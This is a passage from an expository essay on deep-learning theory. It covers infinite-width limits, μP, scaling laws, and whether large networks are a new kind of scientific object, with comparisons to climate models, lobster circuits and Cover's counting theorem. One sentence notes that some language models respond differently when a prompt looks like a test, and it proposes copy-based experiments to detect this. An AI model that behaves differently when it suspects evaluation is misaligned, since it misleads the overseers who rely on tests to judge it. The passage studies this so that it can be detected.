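The formula requires special starting weights that stop the modes from interfering with each other. This is a big assumption, so Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with networks that started from small random weights. The task had 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 properties to predict, and the network had 32 hidden units. The last layer alone had 32,000 weights, while the formula needs at most 32 mode strengths, plus $u_0$ and $\tau$. The formula approximated the simulated learning curves reasonably well, even for a network with nonlinear units, although Saxe and colleagues say that this last agreement probably depends on the problem.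 The formula could easily have failed this test, because the random starting weights broke its assumptions, but the test used only one kind of artificial data.

The solution also doesn't cover nonlinear networks, which matter most in practice. Simon and colleagues list many solvable nonlinear networks, each of which captures one aspect of learning, but they admit that no framework unites them.

### Infinitely many units

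Physicists often simplify a problem by treating a system as infinitely large. The ideal gas law comes from a limit of infinitely many particles, yet it works for the air in a tyre. For networks, the best-studied limit is infinite width, where the number of units in each layer grows without bound. There are two such limits, and they behave very differently.

Suppose a network adds up the contributions of 10,000 hidden units, each starting at random as +1 or −1. Most of them cancel, leaving a total of around 100, the square root of 10,000. To keep the output near 1, the designer divides the total by 100. To raise the output by 1, training then has to raise the total by 100, or only 0.01 per unit. With a hundred million units, the change is 0.0001 per unit. As the number of units approaches infinity, the network becomes what theorists call lazy, meaning that its output changes as much as it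 needs to while every weight stays practically where it began.

Lazy networks are easy to analyse because their weights hardly move during training. The output therefore depends almost linearly on the changes in the weights, and training becomes a form of linear regression. The neural tangent kernel then determines how the network learns from its data. This function gives, for any two inputs, how much a training step on one changes the output for the other. Theorists can calculate it from the architecture and use it to predict the network's error on new data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) attributes these networks' preference for smooth functions to the kernel. Lazy networks also show double descent, in which the error on new examples rises and then falls again as models get larger. But their hidden units never learn to respond to anything new, and the theory often overestimates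 how much data a real network needs.

To get the other limit, the designer divides the total by 10,000 instead of 100. The output then starts near 0.01, and raising it by 1 requires each unit's contribution to rise by 1, however many units there are. The weights have to move a long way, and the hidden units can adapt to the data. This is the rich, or feature-learning, regime. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), Yang and Hu proved that across a broad family of scalings, an infinitely wide network either learns features or reduces to a kernel, but not both. When they trained networks to represent words, the lazy network's representations of American cities and states were essentially random, while wider feature-learning networks separated cities from states more clearly than narrower ones.

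*Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) disputes the conclusion of many theorists that the feature-learning limit is the one that resembles practice. It argues that an infinitely wide layer of random units already contains every feature the final layer could need, so freezing the features shouldn't matter. It says lazy networks do badly because theorists usually train them with plain gradient descent, while the best real networks use more sophisticated rules such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. A lazy limit with a rule like Adam's closed the performance gap. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) also proposes a way to recover features from the lazy limit. This work doesn't contradict Yang and Hu's theorem, but it makes the poor results of lazy networks weaker evidence for the importance of feature learning, because the training rule differed as well.

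Simon and colleagues state the assumption behind all this work and call it the Discretization Hypothesis. They propose that a real network roughly approximates an infinite one, much as the grid in a weather model approximates continuous air. If so, a smaller network takes less compute but is generally worse. They say the hypothesis would be false if being finite had a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

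### Tuning a small network to train a large one

The most useful result of the infinite-width theory concerns hyperparameters, such as the step size. Trying twenty step sizes on a very large network is too expensive, and trying them on a small one doesn't normally help, because the best step size gets smaller as the network gets wider.

The theory separates the two effects by writing the step size as

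$$\eta = \eta_0 \times \text{width}^{c}$$

Experiments on a small network determine $\eta_0$, and the mathematics supplies $c$. If $c$ is −1, for instance, a network 32 times as wide needs a step 32 times smaller, with the same $\eta_0$. The set of scalings that keeps features changing at any width is called the maximal update parametrization, or μP. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports tuning small networks for machine translation, language modelling and image classification, then transferring the settings to large ones without further search. The prediction could easily have failed, since the best step size for the large network could have differed from the predicted one.

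But a rule can work for a different reason than researchers think. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) studies μP when the training rule also includes weight decay, which in its usual version multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ is another hyperparameter. If μP makes $\eta$ 32 times smaller, the decay also becomes 32 times weaker unless someone raises $\lambda$ to compensate. In experiments on language models with up to a billion parameters, the step size transferred well only with this compensation. For most of training, weight decay rather than μP kept feature learning stable across widths. The limit behind μP assumes that a network is very wide compared with the number of examples in each training step, which is often false in practice.

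Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully explain why transfer works so well at realistic sizes. The transfer experiments are therefore good evidence that hyperparameters follow simple rules, but weaker evidence for the infinite-width explanation of those rules.

### Laws found by measurement

Experiments revealed some regularities before anyone could derive them. One concerns sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. If the loss is $\frac{h}{2}w^2$ for a single weight $w$, the sharpness is $h$, and a step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta h$. With a step size of 0.01 and a sharpness of 190, the factor is −0.9, so the weight overshoots zero but gets closer each time. With a sharpness of 210, the factor is −1.1, and each overshoot is bigger than the last. The boundary between these two behaviors is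 $2/\eta$, which is 200 here.

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen, one of Simon's co-authors, and others found that networks drift up to the boundary during training. When they trained several architectures on small photographs, using all the data at every step, the sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$ and then hovered there. When they changed the step size, the sharpness levelled off at the new value of $2/\eta$. Theorists have since worked out that training doesn't blow up because the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. They can't yet explain why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

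The law with the most influence on practice describes the loss of language models. Its usual form is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict every next word. The other two terms are the costs of having too small a network and too little data. The law describes networks with billions of weights using five fitted numbers.

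Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 networks and obtained

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model, which had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. It predicts a loss of 1.94 for a network with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about as much computation to train. Hoffmann's team built this network, called it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Like DeepMind, other companies had been using too much of their computation on size and too little on data.

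But the five numbers were wrong. They implied that a network with Chinchilla's budget should have been about half its size and trained on about twice the data. This conflicted with the team's two other methods, which didn't use the formula and gave roughly 20 tokens per parameter. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of about 240 training runs from a graph in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They got 1.82 for $E$, 482 for $A$, 2,085 for $B$, and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. With these values, the best network for Chinchilla's budget has about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion training tokens, close to Chinchilla's actual size and data. They also noticed that the original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team found that their fitting program had stopped before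 reaching the best values.

$B$ changed by a factor of five between the two versions of the formula, but both predict similar losses for Chinchilla, 1.94 and 1.97. A larger $B$ with a larger exponent and a larger $E$ gives nearly the same curve over the measured range. The data are therefore consistent with different settings, and the differences matter when someone uses the formula to plan a much bigger network.

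How far such a formula extrapolates seems to depend on what it is used to predict. Samir Gadre and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted the loss of a network with 6.9 billion parameters from experiments that used 300 times less computation. They had similar success with a smaller network trained on far more data than Chinchilla's ratio calls for. People usually care more about what a model can do than about its loss, but abilities have been harder to predict. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined existing results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time, and that apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely.

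Nobody can yet predict the exponents for a new dataset and architecture. Most explanations attribute them to structure in the data, but Simon and colleagues note that the architecture and the training rule may matter too. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) discusses how the laws interact with constraints that physicists build into their networks. The infinite-width limits don't help much here, because an infinitely large network can fit a fixed dataset perfectly, so the limit can't show how the loss depends on size. Theorists would have to let the network and the dataset grow together, which is harder to analyse.

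### Objections and replies

In a section on reasons for doubt, Simon and colleagues consider the objection that a theory of deep learning may not exist, since able people have looked for one for decades. They answer that the networks worth explaining are recent, that many more researchers now work on the problem, and that the major sciences took decades too. This is a fair reason to keep trying, but researchers could give the same reason after almost any amount of failure.

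A more specific worry is that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full account of such a model is far off, but point to "local theories" that already help with parts of the work, such as scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical reply published online, finds these applications weak. Its author says that learning mechanics has mostly explained results that were already known, and that engineers who train language models report little use for it. The review accepts μP as an exception but adds that one can find the same rules by experiment or with a toy model. *Position* (2026), an essay on how machine-learning research should work, likewise complains that the science of deep learning often relies on stylised models very unlike the systems people use.

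The review is right that scaling laws don't yet count for much as a success of theory, since people found them by measurement and nobody has derived the exponents. Its criticism of μP, that a toy model can yield the same rule, is a little harsh because toy models are among the programme's main methods.

Another objection is that what matters is how a model behaves, and a theory of weights and losses is too fine-grained to describe that. In response, Simon and colleagues compare their subject to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality to psychology. They expect to need all three. The review argues that learning mechanics then cannot reveal the algorithm a particular network has learned, and so isn't a theory of deep learning as a whole. Simon and colleagues would probably accept most of this. For example, a theory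 of average learning curves would not have revealed the five frequencies in Nanda's network.

Stein and Raidl raise a deeper doubt, although they aren't replying to Simon and colleagues. They agree that researchers have complete access to training, but they think some of the difficulty may be irreducible. In one experiment they cite, the choice of distribution for the random starting weights changed the error on new examples by up to 12%. In another, an invisible change to one training image reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. If small changes to a training recipe have large effects, even an expert can't roughly predict what a new recipe will do.

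The experiment on starting weights counts more against learning mechanics than the one on flipped answers. The flipped answers concern individual images, and a theory of macroscopic quantities needn't predict them as long as the overall error stays about the same. But the starting weights affect the error on new examples, which is a quantity the theory is supposed to predict. Theorists have begun to explain this sensitivity, since the lazy and rich limits are partly a theory of how the scale of the starting weights changes training. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that finding the right level of coarse-graining may be a promising route.

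Simon and colleagues also consider that AI might work out the theory before people do. They reply that theory is already useful, that people and machines will probably work on it together for some time, and that anyone who wants to oversee AI systems will need a theory that humans can follow. The review's author finds this the weakest of their answers, mainly because of doubts that existing theory is useful.

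The last objection is that the missing theory is one of data. Very different architectures learn the same tasks about equally well, so the explanation may lie in the data. Simon and colleagues say that theories of training and data are both necessary, and that theirs should include the structure of data. A commenter on the review goes further, taking the fact that sophisticated theories of learning explain little about the best language models as evidence that the complexity is in the data. The reviewer replies that the training process must matter too, since a rock can't generalise from any amount of data, and asks why anyone should assume that either training or data can provide an adequate explanation.

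*thoughts on learning mechanics* is a sympathetic essay by a researcher in the field who reports never having seen a satisfying theory of data. The closest candidate it mentions assumes that the answer depends only on a single weighted sum of the inputs, which is obviously not true for a sentence or a photograph. The essay suggests scaling exponents as a test, because an exponent is one number that depends on the data, the architecture and the training rule together. A theory that predicted the exponent for a new dataset before anyone had trained a network on it would have to be roughly right about all three.

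## The view that large networks are a new kind of scientific object

The first three views compare networks or their training to a theory, a laboratory animal or a gas. The fourth view is that each comparison fails in some respect, because nothing scientists studied before has the same combination of properties as a large network.

People make large networks without designing what is inside them. An engineer who builds a telescope decides where every lens goes, but the engineers who train a language model specify a training procedure and find out afterwards what the network can do. In this way a network is like an organism, except that experimenters can copy and record it exactly. Scientists can copy a theory exactly too, but its inventors usually understood it before publishing it.

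*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* adds that the field produces the objects it studies. Atoms and planets existed before physicists and don't change while physicists study them. Each generation of AI systems has abilities and faults that the last one lacked, so explanations always lag behind the systems. Making the objects one studies is not unique to AI, since chemists have been studying substances they made themselves for well over a century.

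### Open to inspection and still opaque

In the 2000s, the philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to a person if that person doesn't know every element of it that matters for justifying the result. He called it essentially opaque if nobody with human abilities could know all those elements.

Opaque computations existed before neural networks. For example, nobody follows the billions of arithmetic steps behind a weather forecast. But meteorologists know what each equation in the program is for, while people usually don't know what the weights of a trained network are for.

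Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person at a particular time, so it can disappear. The small network that adds on a 113-hour clock was opaque to everyone until researchers worked out that it was rotating numbers around circles. Nobody knows whether a network with billions of weights is essentially opaque or just hasn't been studied enough. The case for calling large networks a new kind of object is much stronger if they are essentially opaque.

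*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) presents three claims about scientific knowledge that cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless someone can derive them from established principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. The paper keeps the first two and rejects the third. It defends this choice using the philosopher Alexander Bird's account of scientific knowledge, which doesn't require any individual scientist to have the knowledge.

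### Doing without simplicity

In *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, the philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that scientists have changed what they value. After Newton, scientists came to treat simplicity as a guide to truth and to suspect that ugly equations were wrong. Like Linehan, Winsberg sees no reason to expect simple theories to work everywhere.

His explanation is scale separation. An astronomer can predict a planet's orbit without tracking its atoms, because the atomic details have a negligible effect at that scale. In a folding protein, the hydrogen bonds, electrical forces and surrounding water act at roughly the same scale and all matter at once. Trying every shape is also impractical. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ shapes, and checking a trillion every second would take far longer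 than the age of the universe.

In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) re-examine the preference for simple models in light of similar successes, including in climate forecasting. They point to the surprising benefits of using more parameters than data points, and to a growing recognition that scientific models are misspecified, meaning that some of their assumptions are wrong. If all the available models are wrong, the simplest isn't necessarily the closest to the truth.

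Andrews disputes the idea that machine learning differs in kind from earlier science, and blames its popularity on a "theory-free ideal" of objectivity. Any method of generalising from data needs some concepts or theory to get started. AlphaFold 2's designers, for example, gave it the sequences of related proteins because evolutionary biology had already shown why these would help. Winsberg could accept this, because a theory that helps to build a network need not be a simple theory of protein folding.

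Scale separation also matters for networks as objects of study. If a network's small-scale details have little effect on its overall behavior, a theory with few quantities can describe that behavior. The law relating loss to the number of parameters and the amount of data suggests that some details do have little effect. Performance on particular tasks has been much less regular.

### Studying what a model does

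Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, make the most detailed proposal for how to study such objects. A complex system has parts that are fairly well understood, but its overall behaviour is hard to predict from them, as waves are hard to predict from the properties of a water molecule. They think language models are complex systems because the models' behaviours are "discovered, not designed".

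The main example for this view is copying. To summarise an article, a model has to reproduce names it has never encountered. In 2017 some engineers built a copying mechanism into a network to do this. The transformer had no such mechanism. Its designers had removed the step-by-step processing of older networks so that it would run efficiently on parallel hardware, and the ability to copy appeared as a side effect. Researchers noticed the behaviour before they found the internal parts responsible for it.

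Holtzman and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that a company releases a "Newformer", which beats every transformer but has a completely different architecture. Nobody can afford to train another, and smaller versions don't behave in the same way. Most methods for examining the inside of a transformer would be useless. But researchers could still ask whether the Newformer repeats itself as often as transformers do, or whether it copies when it paraphrases. Holtzman and colleagues therefore want a catalogue of behaviours, which they regard as rules that predict some aspect of a model's output. They would choose the rule $B$ that makes

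$$|C(B)| + \alpha\,H(M \mid B)$$

as small as possible. Here $|C(B)|$ is the number of bits needed to write the rule down, and $H(M \mid B)$ is the average number of bits still needed to specify the model's output for someone who knows the rule. The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight the outputs get.

Suppose a model gets stuck in a loop on half of all prompts, and we only want to predict whether it will. Without a rule, each prompt leaves one bit of uncertainty. A rule that is right nine times in ten, whether it predicts a loop or not, reduces this to 0.47 bits, saving 0.53 bits per prompt. If the rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, the total saving exceeds its length after about 1,900 prompts. However complicated the model is, Holtzman and colleagues still want the shortest adequate description of what it does.

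Holtzman and colleagues also call generative models the easiest complex systems to study, because researchers can record, repeat and alter everything, and because measuring a model doesn't change it. They did warn that prompts can contain accidental giveaways, but the last advantage now looks doubtful because researchers have since found that some language models respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. All the advantages also depend on having the weights. A company that offers a model only through the internet can change it without telling anyone, and if it fixes a fault that researchers report, their experiment has changed the model they were studying.

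### Networks as measuring instruments

*Are the AI models used in science really models?* (2026) classifies most of the networks that scientists use as measuring instruments, a much older category. It starts from the premise that an object functions as a type of model if scientists use it for the same purposes as models of that type. The philosopher Emily Sullivan had proposed that networks function as toy models, very simple models that show how something could happen. For instance, a network that predicts diseases from medical records shows that records alone can be enough for an accurate diagnosis, without explaining how any patient became ill.

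The paper tests this against economics and finds that economists mostly use networks to predict and to measure. Its main example is a trial in which economists paid farmers in India not to burn crop residue after harvest, a common practice that pollutes the air. The economists couldn't check the fields in person, because they didn't know when each farmer would harvest and the traces of a fire vanished within days, so they trained a program to find burn scars in satellite images and used its output to compare the groups. Paying only after an inspection made no difference, while paying part of it in advance reduced burning significantly.

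A thermometer's reading is a property of the thermometer, and we need a model to infer a liquid's true boiling point from several readings. The program's reports of burn scars are also readings. The economists need a model to infer from a scar that a farmer burned the field, and that model includes the assumption that nothing else caused the scar. If networks are instruments, we should expect them to help scientists predict and intervene, but not to provide explanations.

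This describes the economists' work well, but it classifies a use, and one object can have several. A fruit fly, for example, is a pest in a kitchen and a model organism in a laboratory. The paper makes an exception for fields such as neuroscience, where a network may represent part of the brain. It also mentions that the economists' final study used a random forest, a collection of decision trees, instead of a neural network. As the paper argues, this doesn't affect the point about function, but it does mean we can't use function to determine whether there is anything new about large networks.

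### Tuning a climate model

Climate models are a harder test for the claim of novelty, because they are also enormous programs whose behaviour surprises the people who wrote them. A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into boxes, often about 100 kilometres wide, and applies the physics of heat and moving fluids to each. Most clouds are smaller than a box, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas. These contain parameters that observations pin down only roughly, such as how fast ice crystals fall or how humid a box must be before clouds form. Modellers tune them by running the model, comparing the results with measurements such as the energy the Earth sends back to space, adjusting a few parameters within plausible limits and running it again. This resembles training a neural network, except that there are far fewer parameters and each has a physical meaning.

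Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010) that evidence bears on a complex climate model only as a whole. Suppose the cloud module reflects 3 watts per square metre too much sunlight and the sea-ice module reflects 3 watts too little, so the total is right. If a team then replaces the cloud module with a perfect one, the total is wrong by 3 watts, and the improvement looks like a mistake. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to understand a complex climate model by analysing its parts. They also doubt that different climate models will ever converge.

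*Fixing high ECS models* (2022) discusses several climate models from a recent international comparison whose equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, fell outside the consensus range. Modellers can't correct this number directly, because it results from the interaction of all the model's parts.

O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, is more optimistic, because climate scientists do succeed in tracing errors to their sources. He recommends that they state in advance which errors they expect and compile an "error repertoire", an idea he adapts from Mayo. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020) explain in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* that even several million lines of code can only approximate the climate, so scientists now commonly base projections on many models rather than one.

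The data used to tune a model can also support it, but how strongly depends on what other data tuning could have made it fit. In Popper's example, an astronomer could use all four positions of a planet to fit a circle, and a perfect fit would still be evidence of a circular orbit, because most sets of four points don't lie on any circle. Similarly, if one cloud formula can reproduce the past century's temperatures at some plausible setting and another can't at any plausible setting, the record supports the first over the second, even though the modellers tuned both to it. Training data give an overparameterised network much less support, because it could have fitted almost any data.

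### Twenty million lobster circuits

Neuroscientists have studied systems in which many different parameter settings work equally well. One example is a small group of neurons that drives part of a lobster's stomach. Three types of neuron fire bursts one after another, and the sequence repeats about every one and a half seconds. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven connections. They gave each connection one of five or six strengths and chose each neuron from five or six versions, which made $5^6 \times 6^4$, or 20,250,000, circuits. Simulating them all took several months.

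About four million circuits produced the bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues took recordings from 99 lobsters and worked out the normal range of 15 features, such as the length of each burst. Of the simulated circuits, 452,516 were within the range on all 15. Every possible combination of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven connections took every strength from zero to the maximum. The remaining connection was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. The search therefore identified one connection strength that the rhythm depends on and six that can vary widely, provided that the others compensate.

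Many settings would work, but lobsters may use only a few of them. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether searching a database of models can settle how real circuits are built, and consider the matter still open. Some direct evidence of variation comes from crabs. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, measured three kinds of potassium conductance (how easily potassium ions flow through a cell's membrane) in the same neuron in each of 22 crabs, and found that each kind varied by a factor of three or four. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, later tested experimentally how far different combinations of properties can produce the same activity.

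Researchers usually respond to such variation by taking the average, but Golowasch and colleagues showed that an average model can behave unlike any of the models that went into it. They generated 2,000 model neurons with random conductances and found 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. When they built a neuron with the average conductances of those 164, it fired three spikes per burst.

To fire a second spike, these neurons need enough potassium conductance to recover from the first and enough sodium conductance to start another. A one-spike neuron is therefore short of at least one of them. One of the 164 had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20, and another had 50 and 100. Their average, 225 and 60, isn't especially short of either. A model neuron with nearly these values did fire more than one spike, although its other conductances were different. Averaging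 worked well for neurons that fired two or more spikes, so whether it fails depends on the shape of the region of working settings.

Artificial networks can fail in the same way. Suppose a network computes XOR with two hidden units, one that switches on when at least one input is on and one that switches on only when both are. Their output weights are +1 and −1. Swapping the two units along with their output weights doesn't change what the network computes. But if we average the weights of the original and swapped versions, the hidden units become identical and both output weights become zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input.

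### An old problem

Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, described this sort of difficulty in *Science and Complexity* (Weaver, 1948). Early physics was good at what he called problems of simplicity, which have only a few variables, such as the path of one ball on a billiard table. With ten or fifteen balls, the calculation becomes unmanageable. With millions, it gets easier again if we only ask about averages, such as how often a ball hits the cushion. Weaver called problems of this last kind disorganised complexity. Life insurers use the same approach to predict roughly how many customers will die in a given year without knowing when any one of them will.

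Problems of organised complexity lie between these, where a sizable number of parts work together as a whole. Weaver's examples include what makes an evening primrose open when it does and what determines the price of wheat. *Warren Weaver's "science and complexity" revisited* (Seising, 2012) quotes him as saying that "something more is needed than the mathematics of averages". He hoped that digital computers and interdisciplinary teams would provide it.

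A large network has as many parts as a problem of disorganised complexity, but training organises them. Averages may be enough to predict the network's loss, but they don't explain how it computes XOR, just as they don't explain how a lobster's neurons keep time. Scientists had the problem of explaining organised systems before anyone built a perceptron. Weaver hoped computers would solve it, but computers have since produced more such systems to explain.

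### What would make it a new kind

Calling a group of things a kind is useful when we can infer facts about one member from another. For example, chemists who have measured the melting point of one sample of gold know the melting point of the next. Calling the kind new also suggests that the methods used for older kinds won't be adequate.

Many of the good practices that large networks seem to call for already exist in other fields. Climate scientists compare many models and track their typical errors. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later paper on the lobster circuit, reports tests on 100 models with different parameters and similar output, so that the results wouldn't depend on one arbitrary setting. People who study networks could do the same with several training runs, and could report how the runs differ instead of describing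 an average network. They could also tie each finding to a stored set of weights instead of a product name, much as zoologists tie the name of a species to a preserved specimen.

Exact copying allows at least one experiment that isn't borrowed from other sciences. Psychologists have long worried that people behave differently when they guess what a study is about, and they can't give the same person the same task twice without the first attempt affecting the second. An experimenter can give two identical copies of a network the same task, remove every sign of a test from one version of the task, and compare the results over many runs. If researchers came to expect this control in every study of a model's behaviour, the field would have a standard of evidence that no science of people or animals could meet.

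The Newformer would test whether large networks form a kind or have only their size in common. If researchers could use behaviours catalogued in transformers to predict what a network with a quite different architecture would do, rather than having to start the catalogue again from nothing, there would be something general to know about large networks.

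## Does a large number of parameters make a good fit worthless?

AlphaFold 2 passed a hard blind test with 93 million parameters, although Fermi had thought Dyson's four were too many. Counting parameters is a rough substitute for counting how many different sets of data the model could have fitted. If it could have fitted nearly all of them, its fit to one set is no evidence of a pattern. Mathematicians can count these sets exactly for a single unit. For large networks they need less direct methods, and the results don't always increase with the number of parameters.

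### Counting the labellings a unit can produce

Suppose the unit from the rent example now labels a flat expensive (+) if its sum is positive and cheap (−) if its sum is negative. It still has three adjustable numbers, two weights and a bias. If we plot each flat as a point, with area along one axis and distance along the other, the sum is zero along a straight line. The unit can therefore reproduce a set of labels only when some straight line separates the +s from the −s.

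Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives a formula for the number of such labellings, which several mathematicians had found before him. For $P$ points and $N$ adjustable weights, counting the bias as a weight, it is

$$C(P,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

where the bracket stands for the number of ways to choose $k$ things out of $P-1$. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which here means that no three are in a line.

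A unit with three weights can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings of four points. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are XOR and its reverse. For six points the unit can produce 32 of 64 labellings, and for twelve only 134 of 4,096.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, explains why the count falls behind. Every labelling that the unit could already produce remains possible when we add a point, with at least one label for the newcomer. Both labels are possible only if a separating line can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the line through a point uses up one weight, so

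$$C(P+1,N) = C(P,N) + C(P,N-1)$$

Going from four points to five adds eight labellings to the 14, while the number of all labellings doubles from 16 to 32.

Now suppose someone labels the flats by coin toss, so there is no pattern to find. There is still a 7 in 8 chance that the unit can fit four flats perfectly, but only about a 3% chance that it can fit twelve. In Mayo's terms, fitting twelve flats is a fairly severe test of the claim that the labels are related to area and distance, while fitting four is hardly a test, even though the unit has three parameters in both cases.

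For any number of weights, exactly half the labellings are possible when there are twice as many points as weights. Cover calls this the unit's capacity. The change around it gets more abrupt as the number of weights grows. A unit with 100 weights can produce over 99.99% of the labellings of 150 points, but fewer than one in a hundred million of the labellings of 300. Weyl's condition that there should be fewer parameters than observations is too lenient here, since 100 weights and 150 points meet it and a perfect fit would still mean nothing. (A label is only a yes or a no, so it constrains the weights less than a measured quantity would.)

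A fit can be good evidence of a pattern and still leave many predictions open. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some of the lines that fit the old points put it on the + side and others put it on the − side. Averaged over all the labellings the unit can produce, the proportion of ambiguous cases is $C(P,N-1)/C(P,N)$, which falls slowly:

| Points | Possible labellings | Labellings the unit can produce | Chance of fitting random labels | Chance that a new point is ambiguous |
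|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 88% | 57% |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 50% | 38% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 134 | 3% | 18% |

Real data are rarely in general position. The pixels of a photograph, for instance, are strongly correlated. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend Cover's count to data that occupy only a small part of the available space. Suppose a unit has 1,000 weights, one for each pixel, but all the pictures lie in a flat region with ten dimensions. If the pictures are in general position within that region, the unit can produce exactly as many labellings as a unit with ten weights, so its capacity is 20 pictures instead of 2,000. Training may change the other 990 parameters, but they don't help the unit fit anything.

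### The VC dimension and Popper's dimension

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis based a theory of learning on a similar count. The VC dimension of a class of models is the largest $n$ for which the class can label some set of $n$ points in all $2^n$ ways. For our unit it is three. A line can separate three points that form a triangle, however we label them, but Cover's count shows that any four points have at least two labellings that no line can produce.

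The VC dimension resembles Popper's dimension, the largest number of observations that can never contradict a theory, but *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) finds that the two differ. Popper's dimension for the same unit is two, because no line can separate the positive points from the negative one when three points in a row are labelled +, −, +. A unit with $d$ inputs has VC dimension $d+1$, but its Popper dimension stays at two. The VC dimension requires only one set of points of a given size that the class can label in every way, whereas Popper's requires that the class can do this for every set of that size.

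Corfield and his co-authors suggest that the two measures suit different activities. They take as an example the claim that a linear rule can tell men from women by weight, height and waist. A Popperian who has found a woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm and a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm will look for a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. Finding her would refute the claim, because the man would lie on a straight line between the two women. VC theory describes someone who takes whatever data arrive. It guarantees, with a certain probability, a minimum accuracy on future cases, provided that those cases are independent and come from the same distribution. That minimum depends on the training error, the number of examples and the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is infinite, there is no guarantee.

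### One parameter is enough to fit anything

The VC dimension often has little to do with the number of parameters. Popper counted sine curves among the simple ones, but Corfield and colleagues point out that the rule "+ if $\sin bx$ is positive", with the single parameter $b$, has an infinite VC dimension. For suitable points, some value of $b$ will produce any labels one likes. (They say it works for any set of points, which is slightly too strong. No value of $b$ gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels +, +, −, +.)

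Measured quantities are no harder to fit than labels. Piantadosi, whose defence of language models as theories came later, constructed a formula with one parameter that can fit any scatter of points. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a similar one and explains the trick:

$$f_\alpha(x) = \sin^2\!\left(2^{x\tau}\arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the position of a data point in the list (0, 1, 2 and so on), $\tau$ sets the precision, and $\alpha$ is the only parameter to fit. Boué finds values of $\alpha$ that draw animals, reproduce a recording of a man saying "Hello world" and generate small colour pictures with 3,072 numbers each.

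A decimal version without the sine shows how it works. Writing the digits of the data 0.31, 0.72 and 0.58 one after another gives $\alpha = 0.317258$. The first two decimal digits of $\alpha$ give back the first value. Multiplying $\alpha$ by 100 and dropping the whole number leaves 0.7258, whose first two decimal digits give the second value. Repeating this step gives the third. The fourth prediction is 0.00, or whatever digits happen to come next in $\alpha$, and has nothing to do with the data.

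The single parameter can hold all the data because it has so many digits. Boué calculates that 1,000 data points at eight bits each need about 2,400 decimal digits. If the parameter had only 16 bits, the model could produce at most 65,536 patterns, one for each value of the parameter, whatever the formula. To judge a good fit, we need to know how many distinguishable patterns the model can produce, which depends on the formula and the precision of its parameters as well as on their number.

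### Networks that fit random labels

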